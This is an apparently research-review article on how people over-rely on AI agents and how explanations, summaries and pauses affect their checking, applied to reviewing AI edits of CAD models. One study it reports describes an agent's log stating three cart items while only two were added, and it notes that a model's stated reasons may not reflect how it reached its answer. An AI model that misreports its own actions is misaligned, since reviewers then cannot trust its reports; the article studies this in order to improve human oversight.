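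In the first study, people gave the agent errands and could inspect its plan, a description of each action, and screenshots. The finished result was wrong in 1 of 9 pizza orders, 5 of 10 recipe lists and 10 of 12 calculations of what a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. In six of the aquarium tasks, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Only three of the six people noticed, and none of those three reached the right answer. In the failed pizza order, the log listed three items in the cart and the participant believed it, but the browser had added only two.

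Participants also found the full record tiresome to read, so the second study tested three shorter summaries of finished tasks: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a written answer with links to the evidence, and a specification listing the requirements the answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made. Eight of the 12 people in the second study had also taken part in the first.

People recognised 39% of wrong answers with the flowchart, 52% with the linked answer and 65% with the specification. Each summary came with different questions, so some of these differences may be due to how hard the questions were. People also took longest with the specification, almost nine minutes per answer compared with six and a half with the others, though these times include thinking aloud.

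People who accepted wrong answers often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart can show that the agent visited the right website and looked up a price without showing that it used the wrong price.

For the third study, the researchers built a new interface around the specification and tested it on 12 new participants. The interface marked each requirement with a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross, and linked to the relevant part of the record. Participants judged four answers with the new interface and four with the standard record, and two of each four were wrong. They had about five minutes per answer and could use the web freely.

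| | Standard record | New interface | Effect size g (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 35 of 48 | 37 of 48 | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Wrong answers accepted | 11 of 24 | 11 of 24 | – |
| Seconds taken to recognise a wrong answer | 271 | 230 | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |

Overreliance was 46% with both interfaces. With the new one, people recognised wrong answers about 40 seconds faster on average, but they were more confident about the ones they missed.

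The green ticks may partly explain this. The researchers wrote the annotations by hand and ticked a requirement whenever the agent had recorded it as met, even if it wasn't. In the study of software agents' skills, by contrast, "passed" meant that an update had been run against a test. A CAD reviewer could easily confuse the two, so a tick beside "a dimension still controls the hole" should mean that the CAD program checked for the dimension and found it.

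The list of assumptions seems more promising. Participants praised it and sometimes used it to find errors. For the plate, "assumes the bracket underneath stays as it is" would point the reviewer to the forgotten bolt hole, which a diff of the plate can't do. But the list will only help if the AI identifies its own assumptions, and two participants worried that a short list meant something was missing.

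### What 12 people can establish

Hedges' g, the effect size in the table, is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores, reduced slightly to correct for small samples. For confidence in missed errors, the difference is 4.82 − 3.64 = 1.18 points and the spread is about 1.35 points. Dividing the first by the second gives 0.88, which the correction reduces to about 0.85. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues treat 0.2 as a small effect, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large.

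With so few people, the intervals matter more than the effect sizes. The interval for speed runs from a very large improvement to a slight slowdown, and the one for accuracy from a medium-sized fall to a large rise. The study didn't detect a change in accuracy with the new interface, but it doesn't rule one out.

The interval for reviewers' confidence is the only one of the study's nine that excludes zero, and it does so by 0.01. It is based on 22 judgements from at most 12 people, so some people contributed more than one. The result justifies a larger study, but it is weak evidence that specifications make reviewers overconfident.

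Twelve participants are enough to show that a problem exists. They had experience with agents, could see the complete record, and could redo the task in a browser, but they still accepted nearly half the wrong answers. That should worry a company that relies on a log of steps to keep its CAD agent safe, even though nobody yet knows how often engineers would miss errors in a log of edits.

The larger experiment on medical questions adds to that worry, since people who saw a diagram of the AI's reasoning opened fewer links.

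### Heatmaps in a factory

The best result for explanations comes from a Siemens factory in Switzerland. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024), 48 workers inspected 200 images of circuit boards, 28 of them defective. An AI gave each board a quality score from 0 to 100. About half the workers saw only the score, while the others also saw a heatmap that coloured the areas the AI had flagged as possible defects. Everyone had a picture of a faultless board for comparison.

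| Average | Score only | Score and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% |
| Defective boards caught | 82.0% | 93.0% |
| Wrong AI predictions accepted | 13.6% | 3.1% |
| Right AI predictions rejected | 6.5% | 1.4% |
| Seconds per board | 5.0 | 4.9 |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of good boards that workers passed and the share of defective boards that they rejected. The heatmap reduced both overreliance and underreliance without slowing workers down. This result is more convincing than most in this field because the workers were experienced and the task was a copy of their real job.

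The overreliance figures call for some caution because the AI made few errors. Its published performance figures imply that it got only five of the 200 boards wrong, missing two defects and flagging three good boards, so the fall from 13.6% to 3.1% depends on how workers handled five images. The study also had no group working without AI. The AI alone had a balanced accuracy of 95.6%. Workers who saw only its score did worse than that, and those with heatmaps did slightly better.

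The heatmap presumably helped because it showed workers where to look. A low score means only that the AI has detected a fault somewhere on a crowded board. Workers who can't find it in a few seconds are likely to conclude that the AI made a mistake. With the heatmap, they can compare the marked spot with the same spot on the faultless board.

Senoner and colleagues repeated the experiment with 113 radiologists looking for lung lesions in chest X-rays. Heatmaps again improved balanced accuracy, from 79.1% to 83.8%. The radiologists accepted more of the AI's correct predictions (82.1%, up from 72.4%), but also more of its wrong ones (49.2%, up from 42.3%). A radiologist has no image of the same patient's chest without a lesion to compare with the highlighted area.

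Design reviewers are somewhere in between. They can compare the edited part with the original to find unwanted changes, but they usually have no picture of the correct result.

### When the highlight is in the wrong place

In *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control*, Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld (2023) tested what happens when an AI highlights the wrong spot. Participants saw pictures of chocolate moulds, each holding 81 bars, and had five seconds to decide whether any bar was faulty. A simulated AI first told them "faulty" or "okay". For half the moulds, a red box also marked the supposed fault whenever the verdict was "faulty".

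They ran two experiments with 30 people each. The second is easier to interpret because it had more trials and used only one type of fault, a small fracture that is hard to spot.

| Second experiment | Verdict only | Verdict and red box |
|---|---|---|
| Errors when the box was on the fault | 32.7% | 1.9% |
| Errors when the box was on an intact bar | 29.3% | 54.1% |
| Errors over all moulds | 24.3% | 12.5% |
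| Seconds per mould | 3.4 | 2.2 |

The first two rows cover only moulds that the AI correctly called faulty. The "verdict only" column is for the same moulds shown without a box.

Overall, the boxes halved the error rate and saved over a second per mould, but the remaining errors were concentrated where the explanation was wrong. In the half of the experiment with boxes, each person saw 85 faulty moulds that the AI had correctly flagged, and 15 of those had a misplaced box. At these error rates, a person would miss the fault in about 9 of the 85, and roughly 8 of those 9 would have a misplaced box. Without boxes, a person would miss the fault in about 27 of 85 such moulds.

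Eye tracking shows how this happened. When the box was in the wrong place, most people searched beyond it, but not for long enough. People spent 1.6 seconds looking at the rest of the mould and looked at the actual fault in 54% of moulds, compared with 2.6 seconds and 75% when there was no box.

In these errors, people checked the box, found an intact bar and overruled a correct warning. They would have been right if they had simply followed the AI. A CAD system that correctly warns of a thin wall but highlights the wrong wall could likewise lead a reviewer to dismiss the warning and let the thin wall go into production.

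### Checking has to cost less than redoing the work

Explanations help in some studies but not in others, and many earlier results were discouraging. *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (Bansal and colleagues, 2021) studied people working with an AI about as accurate as they were. People did no better with explanations than with the AI's answers alone, and the explanations seemed to make them accept more answers, right and wrong. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments on human-AI work in general, in which people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone.

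Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) offer a good explanation for such failures in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. They argue that people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit of being right. In one of the tasks Bansal and colleagues used, people answered questions about a passage of text, and reading the AI's explanation took about as much effort as reading the passage. They had little reason to read either when they could accept the AI's answer.

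A simple version of this account is that checking is worthwhile when:

cost of checking < chance the edit is wrong × cost of an escaped error

Suppose 20% of edits are wrong and an error that goes unnoticed takes 30 minutes to fix later. A reliable check then saves up to 6 minutes per edit on average, so it is worthwhile only if it takes less time than that. If the only way to check an edit is to redo it, and that takes 10 minutes, a sensible designer with no other reason to be careful will accept it unchecked. An explanation that cuts the check to 2 minutes makes checking worthwhile. If the designer could redo the edit in 1 minute, the explanation would make little difference.

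Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the idea in five experiments with 731 people, who had to say which of four exits led out of a maze. An AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some people also saw the AI's proposed path highlighted on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall.

- In small and medium mazes, the highlighted path did not measurably reduce overreliance. In the largest mazes, which take a lot of effort to solve, it did.
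- A path written out in words ("left, up, right" and so on) was no better than no explanation, even though it contained the same information.
- When the path turned blue after crossing a wall, nobody accepted a wrong answer, though only 15 people saw this version.
- Raising the bonus for a right answer from 1 cent to 50 cents reduced overreliance.

Explanations of CAD edits could have the same problem as the written path. A list of 40 operations may describe an edit completely and still take longer to check than redrawing the part. A tool that marks the step where a dimension disappeared, as the blue line marked the wall, should be much more useful.

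### The check also has to settle the question

A later experiment seems to contradict the maze results. In *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*, Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024) had 200 people read short biographies and pick each person's profession from a list of five. This is a third Zhang team, unconnected with the building-model tests. An AI suggested an answer, and about half the participants also saw which words had influenced it. The highlighted words reduced overreliance when the decision was easy. This benefit disappeared as decisions got harder, and the highlights may have increased overreliance for the hardest ones.

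The two teams meant different things by "hard". A large maze takes effort, but it has one answer that anyone can confirm. Zhang and colleagues measured difficulty by how much people disagreed when they worked without AI:

difficulty = 1 − (share choosing the most popular answer − 0.2) ÷ 0.8

The 0.2 is the share each of the five professions would get if everyone guessed at random. If 60% of people choose the same profession, difficulty is 1 − (0.6 − 0.2) ÷ (1 − 0.2) = 0.5. A biography that could equally describe a physician or a surgeon is hard by this measure, however long someone studies it. Highlighting the word "patients" shows why the AI chose "surgeon", but it doesn't help the reader decide whether that choice is right.

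So a check has to settle whether the AI is right, as well as being easy to do. If a highlighted path has no walls in its way, the reviewer knows that the exit is right. But finding that the bar inside a red box is intact doesn't show whether the other 80 bars are, and a reasonable-looking list of steps doesn't show that the agent carried out each one correctly. This seems to me the best way to reconcile the studies, although no single experiment has varied both the effort a check takes and how much it settles.

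For the plate, the AI might offer any of these explanations:

| Explanation | How to check it | What the check settles |
|---|---|---|
| "Moved the hole 5 mm towards the left side" | Read the dimension | Where the hole is now |
| "2 mm of metal is enough for a 500 N load" | Confirm the load and run the calculation | Whether the metal is strong enough |
| "No other part needed to change" | Inspect every part that touches the plate | Whether the bolt still fits, but slowly |
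| "Followed good practice for bolted joints" | No clear way to check | Nothing |

The last explanation is best avoided because it sounds competent but gives the reviewer nothing to measure. There is more reason to be wary if a language model wrote it because, as Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues point out, the reasons a model gives may not reflect how it reached its answer. A reviewer can still treat those reasons as claims to test.

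An explanation that gives a range may be more useful than one that gives a single reason. In *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) had 236 people estimate house prices with an AI's help. One group saw how much each feature of the house had contributed to the AI's estimate. A second saw one set of changes that would have altered the estimate, such as a different floor area. A third saw ranges of such changes, and a fourth saw no explanation.

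Only people who saw ranges estimated prices significantly better than those who saw no explanation, but the three kinds of explanation did not differ significantly from one another. People who saw ranges also let the AI decide more often when they had all the information about a house. That was probably wise, since their own estimates tended to be further off than the AI's, but the researchers did not separately test whether ranges help people reject a bad estimate.

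A range for the plate could read "the centre of the hole must be at least 10 mm from the side to leave 5 mm of metal". A reviewer who sees that line beside the new value of 7 mm can tell without further explanation that the edit breaks the rule.

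## Accepting or rejecting the edit: self-confidence, past errors and lapses of attention

Two designers can see the same diff of the plate, read the same explanation and make opposite decisions. One may have just watched the AI ruin another part, while the other may be new to the job and assume the software is more likely to be right than they are. Their decisions also depend on how tired they are and how finished the edit looks.

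Three experiments from 2021 and 2022 tested some of these influences on design students working on trusses and drones. The experiments used AI systems much older than today's CAD agents, and no one appears to have published a replication with a current one. The evidence on missed errors and on ways to slow people down comes from studies of programming, science questions and medical diagnosis.

### Choosing the next move on a truss

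*Are Confident Designers Good Teammates to Artificial Intelligence?* (Chong, Kotovsky and Cagan, 2022) describes an experiment in which 100 mechanical engineering students worked on 30 unfinished trusses, which are frames of straight bars joined at their ends, like the side of a railway bridge. For each truss, the students had to choose the next change that would most improve its strength-to-weight ratio.

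The students first chose a move by themselves, then saw the AI's suggestion and either accepted it or made any other move. They gained 5 points for a good move and lost 5 for a bad one, then rated how good they and the AI were at designing trusses. For half of the students, the AI was right 80% of the time for the first 20 problems and 20% of the time afterwards. The other half had the less accurate AI first, and nobody warned either group about the switch.

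According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Human designers' dynamic confidence and decision-making with an AI teammate*, students' confidence in the AI changed when it performed poorly, presumably for the worse, but not when it performed well. Students who were more confident in themselves were less likely to accept the AI's move, while confidence in the AI had the opposite effect. Students' self-confidence also dropped when the AI's accuracy switched, even if the AI had just improved. The lab's summary doesn't give the size of these effects.

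When a designer and an AI disagree, it makes sense to go with whichever is more likely to be right. Over the first 20 problems, the students' unaided scores averaged −36 and −34 in the two groups, equivalent to six or seven good moves, or about a third. Most would therefore have done well to accept nearly every suggestion from the 80% AI and few from the 20% one.

Students' skill at trusses was almost unrelated to how often they accepted the AI's move (correlations of −0.03 and −0.04). Among students with the bad AI, the more confident ones accepted fewer of its suggestions and ended with higher scores, although they were mostly no better at trusses than the others. With the good AI, self-confidence was unrelated to acceptance or score. Each group had only 50 students and the analysis involved many correlations, so the overall pattern is more convincing than any single correlation.

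Chong and colleagues also conclude that the students were overconfident, but this is harder to accept because they compared answers to "How good are you at designing trusses?" with scores for individual moves. The students rated themselves slightly below "neutral" on average, and rating yourself neutral isn't the same as claiming to get half the moves right.

In a chess version by the same group, 100 people solved 30 puzzles with an AI that switched between 80% and 20% accuracy in the same way (Chong, Zhang and colleagues, 2022, *Experimental data on trial-by-trial AI assistance, feedback, human confidence and decisions*). Their paper *Human confidence in artificial intelligence and in themselves* (2022) reports that self-confidence, not confidence in the AI, drove the decision to accept its suggestions. People often blamed themselves for the AI's bad advice. Their self-confidence then fell,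 so they relied on the AI even more.

A designer could get into the same loop with the plate. Suppose they accept an edit, the bolt doesn't fit, and they conclude that they worded the request badly. They may well be right, since "move the hole closer to the edge" is vague. But if they blame their wording every time, they will never learn that the AI fails to account for brackets.

### AI help that hurt good teams but improved drones

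Zhang, Raina and colleagues (2021), in *A cautionary tale about the impact of AI on human design teams*, gave teams of designers an AI and abruptly changed the design problem partway through. (This is a fourth Zhang team, unconnected with the building-model tests.) The AI helped low-performing teams before the change but hurt high-performing teams before and after it. Designers in high-performing teams found the work less mentally demanding with the AI and had what the paper calls an "illusion of success".

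The lower workload matters because companies often buy AI tools to reduce workload. If the teams saved effort by no longer checking the AI's ideas, that explains the harm. However, Carnegie Mellon University's *Human & AI Hybrid Teams*, a later summary of the truss research, says that high-performing teams suffered "cognitive overload", which is hard to reconcile with a fall in mental demand.

The drone experiment had a more positive result. In *When faced with increasing complexity* (Song, Soria Zurita and colleagues, 2021), 37 students designed drones with an AI and 33 without one, in two 20-minute sessions. They had a list of increasingly hard targets, such as a drone that flies at least 30 miles at 5 mph or more with a load of 10 lb. The AI looked for designs similar to the student's current drone and offered several, each the best on one measure, such as range or cost.

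Song and colleagues scored each drone like this, then rescaled the results to run from 0 to 1:

quality = range × speed × load ÷ cost

Students with the AI made significantly better drones for the three easier sets of targets. For the fourth set, the difference was not quite significant (p = 0.061), and the researchers conclude that the AI helps less with very complex goals. That conclusion is doubtful for quality, because the effect size was about the same for the fourth set (0.68) as for the third (0.66). The fourth comparison probably included fewer drones, which would make significance harder to reach. Only two students met targets at all four levels, one with the AI and one without.

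The quality score also favours the AI, which picked designs for high range, speed and load and low cost, the four terms in the score's formula. A drone that flies 40 miles scores a third higher than an otherwise identical one that flies 30, even if the target was 30.

| | Truss, one student | Truss, teams | Drone, one student |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's output | One next move | Suggestions from a deep-learning system | Several complete drones |
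| Quality of the AI | Right 80% or 20% of the time, by design | Varied in value with the team and the problem | Among the best designs in a large database |
| Main measure | Acceptance and points | Team performance | Quality score |
| Result | Self-confidence affected acceptance of the bad AI | Hurt strong teams, helped weak ones at first | Better drones, at least for easier targets |

These experiments differ in too many ways to tell which difference mattered. The most likely explanation is how good the suggestions were compared with what people could do alone. Nearly all the students in the drone study were amateurs at building drones, and the AI gave them designs from the top of its database. A strong truss team had less to gain from suggestions and more to lose by following them. The drone software could also calculate the range, speed, load and cost of any design, so students could check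 whether a suggestion met the target before submitting it. In the solo truss task, participants learned whether a move was good only after making it.

The kind of task may also matter. *Understanding How AI-Assisted Evaluation Influences Innovative …* cites a 2024 meta-analysis in which people and AI together gained more when creating content than when making decisions. Reviewing an AI edit is a decision, while designing a drone is mostly creation, so the truss results are probably the better guide, at least where nothing on screen shows whether the edit is right. In Nandy and colleagues' bracket study, for example, people relied on the AI when they couldn't decide from the numbers.

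### Silent defects

The best recent evidence on missed errors comes from programming. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete six short Python tasks with an AI coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In another two, it had an obvious fault that failed the built-in checks and displayed a comment about the problem. In the remaining two, it had a silent defect that passed the checks. Participants were told in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functions.

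Participants readily spotted the obvious faults but fixed the silent defect in only 28 of 71 tasks, leaving 61% as escaped errors. In 34 of the 43 failures, the participant rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was only slightly higher when participants fixed the defect (4.30 against 4.12 in the first round of tasks, and 4.22 against 3.94 in the second).

Few of these people were idle. The researchers traced how far each attempt got:

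| Stage reached | Tasks (out of 71) |
|---|---|
| Did something beyond the required check | 65 |
| Tested a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects by other routes, one through a general check and one by reading the code.

The biggest loss is between the first two stages. In 23 tasks, people only did things like rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to "check" its own work. In one task, the agent's code was meant to total a customer's charges but ignored refunds. Testing it with a cancelled charge was sensible but could not reveal the fault. A charge with an equal refund would reveal it, because the total should be zero and the code would return the full charge.

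In a design model, a silent defect is a fault in an edit that looks right and passes every check the company has set up. One example is a hole that is now 7 mm from the left side, as requested, but held there by fixed coordinates instead of a dimension. Turning the plate around on screen or measuring the 7 mm won't reveal this. Changing the thickness from 8 to 10 mm tests how the model responds to a change, but not whether the hole follows the left side. Stretching the plate by 20 mm does test that. If the plate was drawn around its centre, each short side moves out by 10 mm, while the hole stays put and ends up 17 mm from the left side. The reviewer still has to realise that 17 mm is wrong. In five of the programming tasks, people had the revealing output in front of them but didn't see what it meant.

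Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though the study included only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. A company choosing reviewers for CAD edits should therefore probably give more weight to knowledge of the parts than to experience with the AI.

Participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they recognised the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. The difference doesn't prove that careful people take longer, because participants also had to repair the defects they found. They also spent a larger share of their time not typing when they recognised the defect, which fits with stopping to read and think.

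Results also varied widely between defects. People fixed 75% of the refund errors but only 8% of the defects in another task, so the 61% average is not a general rate for missed errors. The tasks were short and had no consequences, and one participant admitted making less effort for that reason. On the other hand, participants had only six tasks and knew that passing the checks proved little, two advantages that someone reviewing their fortieth edit of an afternoon doesn't have.

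### Tiredness and polish

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, define "approval fatigue" as what happens when an agent asks for permission so often that the user stops reading the requests. They argue that heavy use of AI also weakens the skills needed to supervise it. Their position paper draws on other people's studies, and it is unclear how far the skill loss applies to engineers.

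Tiredness can't fully explain overreliance. In research summarised in *Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI* (2025), overreliance grew even when people used the AI only in short sessions spread over a longer period. Shorter review sessions may still be a good idea, but they won't necessarily keep people alert.

Colombatto (2025), in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, found that people who relied on AI advice gave more detailed answers, probably because the AI was wordy, but they did not check its output properly and missed key information. A CAD edit with neat feature names and a tidy history could also look thorough enough that reviewers miss problems, though none of these studies tested that.

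### What a mistake does to trust, and for how long

People seem to check more carefully after an obvious mistake, but perhaps not for long. In the Dissanayake study, participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when the agent got one task right in between. The second figure comes from six people, and the tasks were not equally hard, so the difference may be mostly luck. Overall, people fixed about 39% of the silent defects that came before a visible failure and 40% of those that came after.

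Feedback on participants' own results may have worked better. After the first three tasks, they learned how their solutions had performed. Their success with silent defects then rose from 28% to 51%, while their confidence hardly changed. In the second round, more of their checks led them to recognise the defect, though they did not check more often. Practice could explain some of the improvement.

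In the betting experiment by Dhuliawala and colleagues, people kept making smaller bets long after the AI had recovered from a run of confident mistakes. This seems to suggest the opposite, but smaller bets show distrust, and people can distrust an AI without finding a defect.

People also don't necessarily trust an AI more when it catches someone else's mistake. Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, had 157 people plan university courses with a human adviser, whose mistakes an AI sometimes caught. Every final schedule was correct. The mistakes reduced trust in the adviser, but seeing the AI correct them did not increase trust in it. If an automatic checker catches bad CAD edits, designers may likewise trust the editing system less without trusting the checker more. Unlike the participants, though, engineers can often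 verify the advice themselves.

### Explanations and pauses that depend on trust

If high trust makes people accept too many AI suggestions, software could intervene only when trust is high. Srinivasan and Thomason tested this idea in *Adjust for Trust* (2026) with doctors diagnosing invented patients and members of the public answering school science questions. For each of 30 questions, participants gave their own answer, saw the AI's, made a final choice, learned the correct answer and then rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

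Trust predicted whether doctors accepted the AI's diagnosis when it differed from their first answer. In these cases, they accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its right diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise. These rates exclude cases in which the doctor independently made the same mistake as the AI, so they understate overreliance compared with measures used elsewhere.

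The software then adapted to each person's trust in the AI. When trust was 4 or less, it gave reasons supporting the AI's answer. When trust was 9 or 10, it gave reasons why the answer might be wrong. Across the tests, inappropriate reliance (overreliance plus underreliance) fell by 9% to 38%, and accuracy improved by 8% to 20%. The 38% and 20% figures come from different experiments and cover only the moments when trust was very low or very high and the person had first disagreed with the AI.

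A test with a real language model, the small and now old LLaMA-3.1-8B, gives a more concrete idea of the benefit. It had 30 people in each group, answering science questions:

| | No intervention | Adapted to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers rejected when trust was low | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Wrong answers accepted when trust was high | 56.4% | 42.4% |
| Decisions correct when trust was low or high | 58.4% | 67.8% |

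People still accepted more than four in ten wrong answers when they trusted the AI highly.

Explanations generally worked less well when everyone saw them every time. Some of their effect may come from the delay, because people who received supporting reasons had to wait 15 seconds before making a final choice.

In a separate test on the science questions, the software made people wait 10 seconds after seeing the AI's answer whenever their trust was above 8. This reduced inappropriate reliance. Showing "AI is thinking..." for 10 seconds before the answer when trust was low did not help. The message was also false, since the AI was doing no extra thinking.

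This system would be hard to copy in a CAD program. Participants reported their trust after every question and immediately learned who was right, whereas a designer may not discover a bad edit for months. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to estimate trust from people's earlier results with the AI, but none of their methods reliably detected very high or very low trust. High trust isn't always a mistake, since a designer who completely trusts an AI that is right 98% of the time is nearly right to do so.

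### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

Another approach is to make people commit to an answer before they see the AI's. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested several "cognitive forcing functions", including this one and a wait. These reduced overreliance compared with ordinary explanations, but people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most.

Having people decide before they see the AI's suggestion does not solve these problems. The truss students chose their own move before every suggestion, and their self-confidence still affected whether they accepted the bad AI's moves. The doctors who accepted 26% of wrong diagnoses had also answered first. In the study by Li and colleagues, people also guessed first, and their confidence still moved towards the AI's.

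A full first attempt at a CAD edit would mean making the edit by hand, which defeats the purpose of the AI. A quicker version is to ask the designer for one expected value before the preview appears, such as "hole centre about 10 mm from the side". If the AI's edit puts it at 7 mm, the designer can see the mismatch and has to resolve it. This would not help the designer catch the lost dimension, because few people would think to write down that the hole should still have one.

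### The cost of slowing down

A 10-second pause on each of 100 edits takes 17 minutes. If an error missed in review takes 30 minutes to fix later, preventing just one would more than make up for the pauses. Actually checking each edit takes much longer. People spent 5 minutes longer on the programming tasks in which they recognised the silent defect, and an extra 5 minutes on each of 100 edits would add more than eight hours.

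Annoyance is harder to measure, but it could easily determine whether a feature stays in use. Designers who have to wait 10 seconds to approve a minor edit, such as a rounded corner, will look for the setting that turns the pause off or let their attention drift to their phones. It makes more sense to interrupt designers only for edits that are hard to undo or that change something no automatic check covers.

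The interruption should also give reviewers a specific check to run. Most people in the programming study were already checking, but many ran the wrong check. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that software should show which requirements the passing checks have not tested, though they did not try this. For the plate, the message could be "No check covers what happens when the length changes", with a button that stretches the plate by 20 mm and shows where the hole ends up.

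## Correcting a wrong edit and counting the time it takes

If an AI moves a hole in a plate to the wrong place and the designer rejects the edit, the hole goes back to where it was and still needs moving. The designer can ask the AI again, fix its version or move the hole by hand. An AI tool saves time only if asking, reviewing, correcting and dealing with missed errors take less time in total than making the edit by hand.

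No published study seems to have timed engineers correcting AI-proposed edits to a parametric model. The closest timings come from repairs to printable 3D shapes and revisions to clothing patterns. Other evidence comes from older design software, text documents and image editing.

### Five ways to correct an edit

Suppose the designer wanted the hole moved 2 mm left, to 10 mm from the left side, but the AI put it at 7 mm. No study has compared all five ways of correcting this, so the middle column is based on judgement.

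| Method | Probably quickest when | In the plate |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrase the request | The AI misread the request and the edit has many steps | "Put the hole 10 mm from the left side and move the bracket hole to match" |
| Change a parameter | One value is wrong and the model is otherwise sound | Type 10 in place of 7 |
| Undo part of the edit | Most of the edit is right and the rest doesn't depend on the wrong part | Keep the moved hole and delete a notch the AI also cut |
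| Revert and regenerate | The AI built the change the wrong way | Restore the old plate if the AI replaced the dimension with fixed coordinates |
| Edit by hand | The edit is short, or the AI keeps getting it wrong | Restore the old plate and change 12 to 10 |

A rephrased request should usually be more specific. In Sun and Sha's terms, the designer can move from stating a purpose to naming an operation or giving numbers. *I Just Need GPT to Refine My Prompts*, a 2026 study of people using AI tools that generate 3D models, found that professionals made a few targeted changes to details such as dimensions and materials in their prompts. Casual users more often turned to ChatGPT or the documentation for help, and some people stopped after one imperfect result. In *PR-CAD*, An, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report that refining a CAD part through a series of requests improved success rates for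 both experts and novices. Speaking a request while pointing at the model may also be quicker than typing it, as it was for the designers Perrett and colleagues recruited.

Changing a parameter is one of the best ways to correct a wrong edit when the right parameter exists. But InstructMesh users were evenly split between typing and sliders, so a correction tool should probably offer both.

Partial undo is difficult in most CAD programs, but *TailorCoPilot* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a system for clothing patterns, supports it by breaking each AI revision into named steps, such as widening one panel. Users can change the numbers in a step, return to an earlier step or regenerate only part of the sequence. The system saves a version only after it passes checks, for example that every outline is closed and the seams match, so users don't go back to a broken pattern.

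Reverting a wrong edit is often safer than asking the AI to correct it. Zou and colleagues found that when GPT-6 Astra revised its CAD models, the errors often rose and fell from one revision to the next, and fixing one problem could cause another.

At some point it is quicker to stop asking. If every attempt has the same chance of success and the designer notices every failure, then:

expected time with the AI = (request + review) ÷ chance that an attempt succeeds

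If each attempt takes 3 minutes and has a 50% chance of success, getting a correct edit takes 6 minutes on average. At a 25% chance, it takes 12. If the edit takes 10 minutes by hand, the designer should take over once the chance of success falls below 30%. Two failures in a row on the same request are a good sign that it has fallen that low.

### When the designer can't find the cause

All of these methods are slower if the designer can see that something is wrong but not why. Gmeiner, Yang and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Exploring Challenges and Opportunities to Support Designers in Learning to Co-create*, before language models could edit CAD files. They watched 14 designers, mostly students, learn AI-based manufacturing tools. Seven designed a ship's engine bracket in Autodesk Fusion 360 by entering loads and limits, from which the software generated finished shapes.

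This was a familiar kind of task, but the designers took between 54 and 160 minutes, and only one of the seven met all the requirements. A common problem was that designers expected the software to divide a load among the bolt holes, but it applied the full load to each hole and produced bulky brackets. Most of them said aloud that they weren't sure how the load was divided, but few worked it out. One designer hesitated to adjust a generated shape by hand, in case that weakened a part the software had optimised.

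The other group designed bottle holders from a material that changes shape when heated. Most avoided the tool's automatic optimisation after one failed attempt and went back to adjusting the design themselves.

Gmeiner and colleagues had no group working without AI, so the times don't show that the software slowed anyone down. The study does show why telling designers to just change a parameter can be poor advice. Some of the more successful designers tried extreme values early on to learn what each setting did, or sketched the forces on the part. The researchers also paired six new designers with people who had already used the tools. These guides often asked "Is that what you wanted?" after each result, which prompted the designers to think before changing anything. *Exploring the Potential of Metacognitive Support Agents for Human-AI Co-Creation* (2025) explores giving a similar role to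 a voice assistant.

### How long repairs take

The InstructMesh study has the most useful repair times. Faruqi and colleagues gave their novices up to 10 minutes per model, and average repair times depended on the fault:

| Fault | Minutes to repair |
|---|---|
| Gaps or tears in the surface | 1.50 |
| Features fused together or duplicated | 1.84 |
| Missing opening | 2.33 |
| Feature cut short | 3.00 |

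Gaps and tears were the hardest faults to notice but the quickest to fix. A tool that pointed out the tears could prevent a failed print, whereas speeding up the repairs would save little time. In a separate test, the software took about 44 seconds to produce each edited model, so much of a 90-second repair may have been spent waiting.

Corrections probably take longer than this in engineering work. The models had no dimensions or history to preserve, and the novices often thought their failed repairs had worked, so these times leave out any later rework.

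The TailorCoPilot study timed 20 people with little or some experience of making clothing patterns. Each did 12 revision tasks, half with TailorCoPilot and half with other AI or CAD tools. They were more likely to finish with TailorCoPilot and were generally faster on medium and complex revisions. On some simple revisions, the more experienced group was about as fast with ordinary CAD, which fits the idea that small changes are best made by hand. But the study didn't time corrections separately, so the gain may have come from better suggestions rather than easier repairs.

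Some CAD papers estimate repair effort without timing anyone. *Pointer-CAD v2* (2026) counts a generated model as repairable if at most three of its faces are wrong, on the grounds that such errors are easy to correct. This count is a reasonable way to compare shapes, but it would miss a lost dimension, which leaves every face in the right place.

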